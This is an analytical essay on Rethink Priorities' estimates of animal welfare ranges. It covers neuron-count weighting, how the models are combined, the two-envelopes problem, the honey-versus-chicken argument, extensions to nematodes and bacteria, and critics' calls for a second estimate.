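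In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, Shriver illustrates weighting by neuron count with a choice between helping ten people and helping 5,000 chickens. Each member of the chosen group would gain two points on a ten-point welfare scale. Humans have about 390 times as many neurons as chickens, so the chickens' gain is worth 5,000 × 2/390, or about 26 human points, against 20 for the people. (Shriver gives 12.82, half the correct figure, and so wrongly favours the people.) At the project's median estimate of 0.332 for chickens, their gain would be worth 3,320 human points.

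Shriver wrote the project's case against relying on neuron counts alone. He first objects that the number of neurons is only a rough guide to how much information a brain can process, which also depends on the connections between neurons, the distances between them and how quickly each can fire again. Birds have small, light neurons because they need to fly, and large bodies need extra neurons for basic sensation and movement. A measure that took all of this into account would be better, but it would lack the main attraction of neuron counts, which is that they are easy to obtain.

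More processing doesn't clearly mean more feeling, either. People don't think a child's pain matters less because the child would do worse on an intelligence test. Intelligence may even blunt suffering, since a person can remember that the pain will soon be over. Neuron counts don't always match our intuitions, since elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans. Shriver notes that a ranking by cuteness would also fit many of our intuitions.

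The evidence from human brains is mixed. Shriver cites a 2012 study in which people with a thicker cortex in one region were more sensitive to heat and cold pain. But studies of chronic pain more often find that regions associated with pain have shrunk. In 2013, Wager and colleagues trained an algorithm to detect acute physical pain from brain scans with more than 90% accuracy. It identified pain by a pattern in which some areas became more active and others less, rather than by the total amount of activity.

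These findings are good evidence against the rule that more neurons mean more pain within one species, but weaker evidence about how humans compare with shrimp. Shriver himself observes that differences within a species are generally small compared with differences between species, and a rule that fails for small differences could still hold roughly for very large ones.

His better argument for preferring traits is that if neurons matter because they make certain abilities possible, researchers can test for those abilities directly. Bees have few neurons, yet experiments have found that they play and can recognise objects across different senses. But this argument works only if the abilities are good evidence of intensity, and the acuity problem gives some reason to doubt that. Nobody has shown that the capacity for reversal learning makes pain worse, or that extra neurons do.

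Rethink Priorities concluded that neuron counts should be one of many contributors to estimates of moral weight. Laing complained that the project hadn't followed its own advice, and suspected that neuron counts had received less than 5% of the weight. They received one ninth in 2023, though this had little effect on the medians for pigs and chickens.

Fischer told Laing that the project could emphasise neurons considerably more without much effect. This is true of a weighted average, but not necessarily of a median, which is what the project published. Given the chicken neuron ratio of 0.0024, neurons would need about 81% of the weight in an average to cut the published 0.332 to a fifth of its value (0.19 × 0.332 + 0.81 × 0.0024 ≈ 0.065). But the median would fall to 0.0024 if neuron counts had slightly more than half the weight in Duffy's mixture, because more than half of the draws would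 then be 0.0024.

### How the range might grow with neurons

All these calculations assume that the welfare range is directly proportional to the number of neurons. Grilo (2025), in *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, instead raises the neuron ratio to a power. An exponent of 1 gives direct proportion, and a lower exponent narrows the gaps between species. He found that an exponent of 0.188 roughly reproduces the estimates in *Weighing Animal Welfare*, explaining about 79% of the variation in their logarithms. With Duffy's neuron ratios, this formula gives 0.37 for pigs, 0.32 for chickens and 0.19 for carp, compared with the book's means of 0.44, 0.40 and 0.24.

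The fit doesn't show that neurons determine how intensely animals feel. Brobin suggested a simpler explanation, that animals need more neurons to have more of the cognitive abilities on the project's list. Many other properties that increase with brain or body size would probably fit the estimates about as well.

The exponent makes a large difference for small animals. A shrimp has about one millionth as many neurons as a human, so its welfare range is 0.000001 if welfare range is proportional to neuron count. With an exponent of 0.188, the range is about 0.07, and with 0.5, the value Grilo preferred in 2025, it is 0.001.

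## Combining the models into one figure, and the charge of false precision

Someone unsure whether a shrimp's welfare range is a millionth of a person's or 7% of it has to combine the possibilities somehow. Rethink Priorities takes a weighted average. *Weighing Animal Welfare* gives 60% of the weight to the simple additive model, 30% to the neurophysiological model (which uses neuron numbers and related brain measures) and 10% to the equality model, which Rethink Priorities had left out in 2023. The table shows how these weights produce the book's figure for shrimp. Each model's estimate already includes the 40% probability that shrimp are sentient.

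| Model | Weight | Estimate for shrimp | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 10% | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| Neurophysiological | 30% | 0.00035 | 0.0001 |
| Simple additive | 60% | 0.066 | 0.040 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.080 |

The equality model has the smallest weight but supplies half of the total for shrimp. It also prevents any species' figure from falling below a tenth of its probability of sentience, whatever is found about its traits or neurons. For shrimp, that minimum is 0.04. The model matters much less for pigs, where it contributes at most 0.10 to a mean of 0.44.

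An average like this barely changes when its low estimates get even lower. If the neurophysiological estimate for shrimp were zero, the average would still round to 0.08. Fischer relied on this when he told Laing that someone could put 20% credence on animals having no welfare range without cutting the estimates tenfold. Grilo, commenting under *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, agreed and pointed out that the cut would be only 20%. But he thought the weights were "close to arbitrary", and he had found just one line about them in the book.

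Grilo compared the weights to a poll asking seven-year-olds how gravity changes with distance. Gravity weakens with the square of distance, so the correct exponent is −2. If 60% of the children chose −2, 20% chose −20 and 20% chose −200, the weighted average would be −45.2. The sensible conclusion is that the children don't know, but averaging turns their guesses into a precise answer. Physicists can correct the children, but another forum writer replied to Grilo that nobody may ever be able to gather the evidence that would settle the weights for welfare ranges.

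If one accepts the models, their weights matter less than this comparison suggests. Cutting the equality model's weight to 1% and scaling up the other two lowers the shrimp figure from 0.08 to 0.048. Lowering the figure tenfold would require dropping the equality model and giving the neurophysiological model about 88% of the weight. The larger uncertainty is whether the simple additive model should get most of the weight, or any, given the doubts about counting traits.

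### The choice of unit

An average of ratios also depends on which species serves as the unit. Suppose there is an even chance that a chicken's welfare range equals a human's and an even chance that it is a hundredth of a human's. In human units, the chicken's range averages 0.505. In chicken units, the human's range is either 1 or 100 and averages 50.5, which makes the chicken's about 0.02 of the human's. The same beliefs give answers that differ by a factor of about 25. Philosophers call this the two-envelopes problem, after a puzzle in which similar averaging seems to show that you should always swap your envelope of money for the other one.

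The researcher Carl Shulman made this objection on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, with the example of elephants and fruit flies. He thought it plausible that moral weight grows with the amount of neural computation that rewards and punishments adjust, which could be millions of times greater in an elephant than in a fly. If this view has a 1% chance of being right, the difference is a factor of a million, and the two animals otherwise count equally, then an elephant's expected moral weight is about 10,000 flies when the fly is the unit. But when the elephant is the unit, a fly's expected weight is 0.99 elephants.

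Shulman concluded that Rethink Priorities had largely determined its results in advance by fixing the human welfare range at 1. He warned that the same procedure could make individual neurons, or programs as simple as a thermostat, outweigh insects. He still favoured more spending on animals at the margin, because so few funders support that work.

Michael St. Jules, a former Rethink Priorities researcher, defended using humans as the unit. He argued that people know their own experiences directly and form their ideas of pleasure and pain from them, so it makes sense to hold the human value fixed and ask how other animals compare. Grilo suggested a geometric mean, which gives 0.1 in the chicken example whichever species is the unit. Shulman replied that if eleven of twelve equally weighted measures compared humanity with one person by mass per person, and only one by total mass, the geometric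 mean would make humanity less than ten times as heavy as one person. A geometric mean is also zero if any of the possibilities is zero, so even a small chance that an animal feels nothing would reduce its estimate to zero.

Fischer's team replied that there are hypotheses in both directions, since more neurons might permit more intense pain, but an intelligent animal might need it less. The team wanted a method in which an unlikely hypothesis couldn't determine the result just by positing the largest gap, and it promised to think more about the problem.

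If the only doubt is how a chicken's pain compares with a familiar human one, St. Jules's defence works well and 0.505 is the expected value. But Shulman's hypotheses also differ on how much a human's pain matters, and knowing what that pain feels like doesn't settle the question. Using human pain as the unit is therefore easier to defend for estimates of intensity than for moral weights.

### What the intervals leave out

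Duffy states that the distributions reflect uncertainty given the project's method and leave out doubts about the method itself. The published interval for chickens is wide, from 0.002 to 0.869, but it doesn't cover those doubts. It allows for the chance that hens lack a listed trait, for instance, but not for the chance that counting traits is no guide to intensity.

In 2018, Muehlhauser guessed with 80% confidence that a year of chicken life was worth between 0.00005 and 10 years of human life. The top of that interval is 200,000 times the bottom, compared with about 430 times for the project's 90% interval. Muehlhauser was estimating moral weight as a whole, which involves more than intensity, and he had little confidence in his numbers.

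Reducing a distribution to one number also requires choosing between the mean and the median. Rethink Priorities published medians in 2023, but a donor who wants to maximise expected benefit needs means. The two are nearly equal for pigs, but for bees Duffy's mean is 0.148 and her median is 0.071. For shrimp her mean is 0.19 and her median is 0.029, so shrimp rank eighth of the 11 species by median and fourth by mean, above carp, bees and salmon.

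The "undiluted experience" model, which can give an animal a wider welfare range than a human, probably accounts for most of the long upper tail that raises the shrimp mean. Duffy notes that this model's results are heavily skewed towards high values. The published upper bounds for pigs, octopuses and shrimp are all above 1, the human value, although Fischer told Laing that using humans as the standard had ruled out any animal exceeding them.

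### Bees, honey and missing caveats

In 2025 Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, used the mean for bees in *Don't Eat Honey*. He calculated that a kilogram of honey requires more than 200,000 days of bee farming, compared with 23 days of chicken farming for a kilogram of chicken. Assuming that a bee's life is a tenth as unpleasant as a chicken's, and adjusting for intensity, he concluded that honey is over 500 times worse than chicken per kilogram. With the same inputs, Duffy's means give a ratio of about 400 and her medians about 190. People generally eat much less honey than chicken, so a per-serving comparison would give a smaller ratio.

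Adelstein wrote that, by the mean estimate, bees suffer about 15% as intensely as people. But that figure is sentience-adjusted, meaning it is discounted for the chance that bees feel nothing. If bees are sentient, the estimate is about 32%.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that nobody who had thought reasonably about the matter could believe the 15% figure. He objected to assuming hedonism, to a method that he said ignores nearly all the evidence about how brains work, and to using the method's output without heavy caveats. He argued that characters in ordinary video games would pass many of the same behavioural tests. He thought neuron counts were a better basis, though still a poor one.

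Another commenter found it plausible that a bee's suffering is about as bad as a human's, but warned that the two-envelopes problem rules out averaging that possibility with the others. If forced to choose, he would have said about 1% as bad. He hadn't read Rethink Priorities' work, so his estimate doesn't support it, but it shows that someone can take bees seriously without accepting 15%. At 1%, and with the figure for chickens unchanged, Adelstein's calculation would still make honey about 27 times worse than chicken per kilogram. Adelstein's conclusion depends at least as much on the number of bee-days and how unpleasant they are as on the bee's welfare range.

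Other people have complained that the numbers get quoted without the assumptions behind them. One forum commenter pointed to Food Impacts, a website that uses the numbers to compare foods and says they come from "the most elaborate research to date". The site lets users change the weights, but it credits the source in a small footnote on a separate page. Someone else replied that most people who quote the figures know their limitations. Even so, they may not mention those limitations to their readers.

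The figures are widely used. Laing reported in 2024 that the careers charity 80,000 Hours had relied on them when it raised factory farming to one of its most pressing problems. In a comment on *Do we need a new Moral Weights Project?*, Grilo said he understood that groups such as Animal Charity Evaluators sometimes use the figures as if they were within a factor of ten of the truth.

Open Philanthropy was more cautious, although it had given Rethink Priorities $315,500 for moral-weight research in 2021. In late 2023 Ariel Simnegar argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the results made cage-free campaigns about 1,000 times as cost-effective as the best global health charities, and that animals should eventually receive most of Open Philanthropy's budget for present-day causes. Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's global health and wellbeing grants, replied that it didn't use Rethink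 Priorities' moral weights. It estimated that the best available grants for animals and for people were within a factor of ten of each other in cost-effectiveness.

Oehlsen attributed the difference to several inputs and declined to give a figure for chickens, so we can't tell from her reply how far apart the two organisations were on welfare ranges. She calculated that a thousandfold gap would mean that 0.85 hen-years of reform are worth a year of human life. In Rethink Priorities' cage-free example, the published median implies about 12 hen-years. Much of the claimed thousandfold gap must therefore have come from other assumptions, such as how much a reform improves a hen's life.

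### Nematodes and bacteria

Small animals also tend to be numerous, so a low minimum welfare range can still produce an enormous total. Grilo's 2025 *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* is an extreme example. Rethink Priorities had run two of its 2023 models on nematodes (tiny worms), plants and microbes without publishing the results as welfare ranges. Grilo used those results, set the other seven models to zero, and multiplied by rough probabilities of sentience.

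This gave a nematode a range of 0.0033. There are about 10²¹ nematodes, so their combined capacity for welfare would be about 400 million times humanity's. Each bacterium got 0.00004, and the total for bacteria was millions of times larger than the total for nematodes. Part of the reason is that a "likely no" still earns some credit. In a model with 37 equally weighted traits, a single "likely no" gives any organism at least 0.0034 if it is sentient, however simple it is. Both models also gave nematodes a wider range than shrimp.

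Grilo thought these ranges were far too high and recommended scepticism about the project's figures. He preferred the geometric mean of each published figure and the animal's neuron ratio, which lowers the estimate for chickens to 0.029 and for shrimp to 0.00017. He still expected effects on microorganisms to be larger than effects on animals.

Fischer refused the extension. He said his team built the models for practical questions, such as whether to prioritise hens over carp or whether one can ignore insects entirely. In his view, the models imply nothing about organisms with an extremely low probability of sentience, though he admitted he had no precise cutoff for "extremely low". He also said Rethink Priorities now stands behind only what it published in the book, which has no figures for silkworms or other larvae.

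Limiting a model to its intended purpose is reasonable, but the missing cutoff is awkward. Duffy's mean probability of sentience is 8.2% for silkworms, which were in the 2023 table, and 6.8% for the nematode *C. elegans*. The medians are much further apart, at 3.9% and 0.4%, so the choice of average determines whether the nematode belongs in a different category from the silkworm. Asked in 2023 about AI systems such as GPT-4, Fischer called their welfare ranges "basically intractable" under hedonism for now, since he saw no reason to think that any of their states were the same type as an animal's.

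### How far off the figures could be

For more familiar animals, Laing estimated how much the medians might have been raised by assuming hedonism (1.5 to 10 times), largely dismissing neuron counts (1.5 to 5 times) and giving animals full credit for human-like behaviour (2 to 10 times). He multiplied these estimates and concluded that less animal-friendly choices could have lowered the medians by a factor of 5 to 500. The figure for chickens would then lie between 0.0007 and 0.066.

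The top of that range requires all three factors at their maximum. Two of them overlap, as Laing acknowledged, because counting neurons and discounting an animal's anxiety both allow for the possibility that its feelings are fainter. Without the neuron factor, the maximum is 100. The multiplier also leaves out choices that lowered the animals' figures, such as scoring unknown traits as zero.

Fischer wanted arguments about the choices themselves. He asked for a reason to think that neuron counts track the intensity of pain, a principled way to discount behaviour, or grounds for expecting another team to find that chickens feel pain much less intensely. Without these, he saw no threat to the project's main finding. In *New Open Access Book*, he states that finding without a number: many farmed animals can probably have pains that aren't much less intense than those humans can have.

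This demand is fair to make of a critic who says the figures are too high. Laing had said he wasn't claiming any of the decisions were wrong, and his multiplier gives no reason to think 0.0007 is closer to the truth than 0.332. The demand is a weaker defence against the charge of false precision, which requires only that reasonable people could have made the other choices and that the project's evidence doesn't exclude them. Grilo estimates that even a reduction by the full factor of 500 would leave chicken campaigns three times as cost-effective as the top global health charities.

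### Calls for a second estimate

In 2025, Laing called for a new team that would start almost from scratch and draw on experts from outside effective altruism. He found it odd that Rethink Priorities had hardly changed its numbers or methods in response to criticism. Fischer replied that there had been few public updates apart from the book because funding "is, and long has been, the bottleneck". He planned further work, including a new way of combining the existing data, adapted from the Bayesian model that Rethink Priorities had built to study digital consciousness.

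A commenter proposed a cheaper project in which a few people would reuse most of the existing data and work on the main points of disagreement. These include measures that scale with neuron count, theories of welfare other than hedonism, and answers to the two-envelopes problem that are less favorable to animals. They could also ask whether invertebrates can feel unbearable pain. This seems a better use of money than another literature review, since most of the disagreement is about what the evidence implies and how to combine the models.

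Fischer has long encouraged people to focus on orders of magnitude, although the 2023 table gives every estimate to three decimal places. In June 2026, replying to Brobin under *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities’s Moral Weights Project*, he wrote that he had "never taken the precise numbers all that seriously". He faulted the project's communication for not stressing the arguments that had led the team to use such toy models. He agreed with Brobin that low confidence is the right attitude, and added that the same applies to the alternatives.
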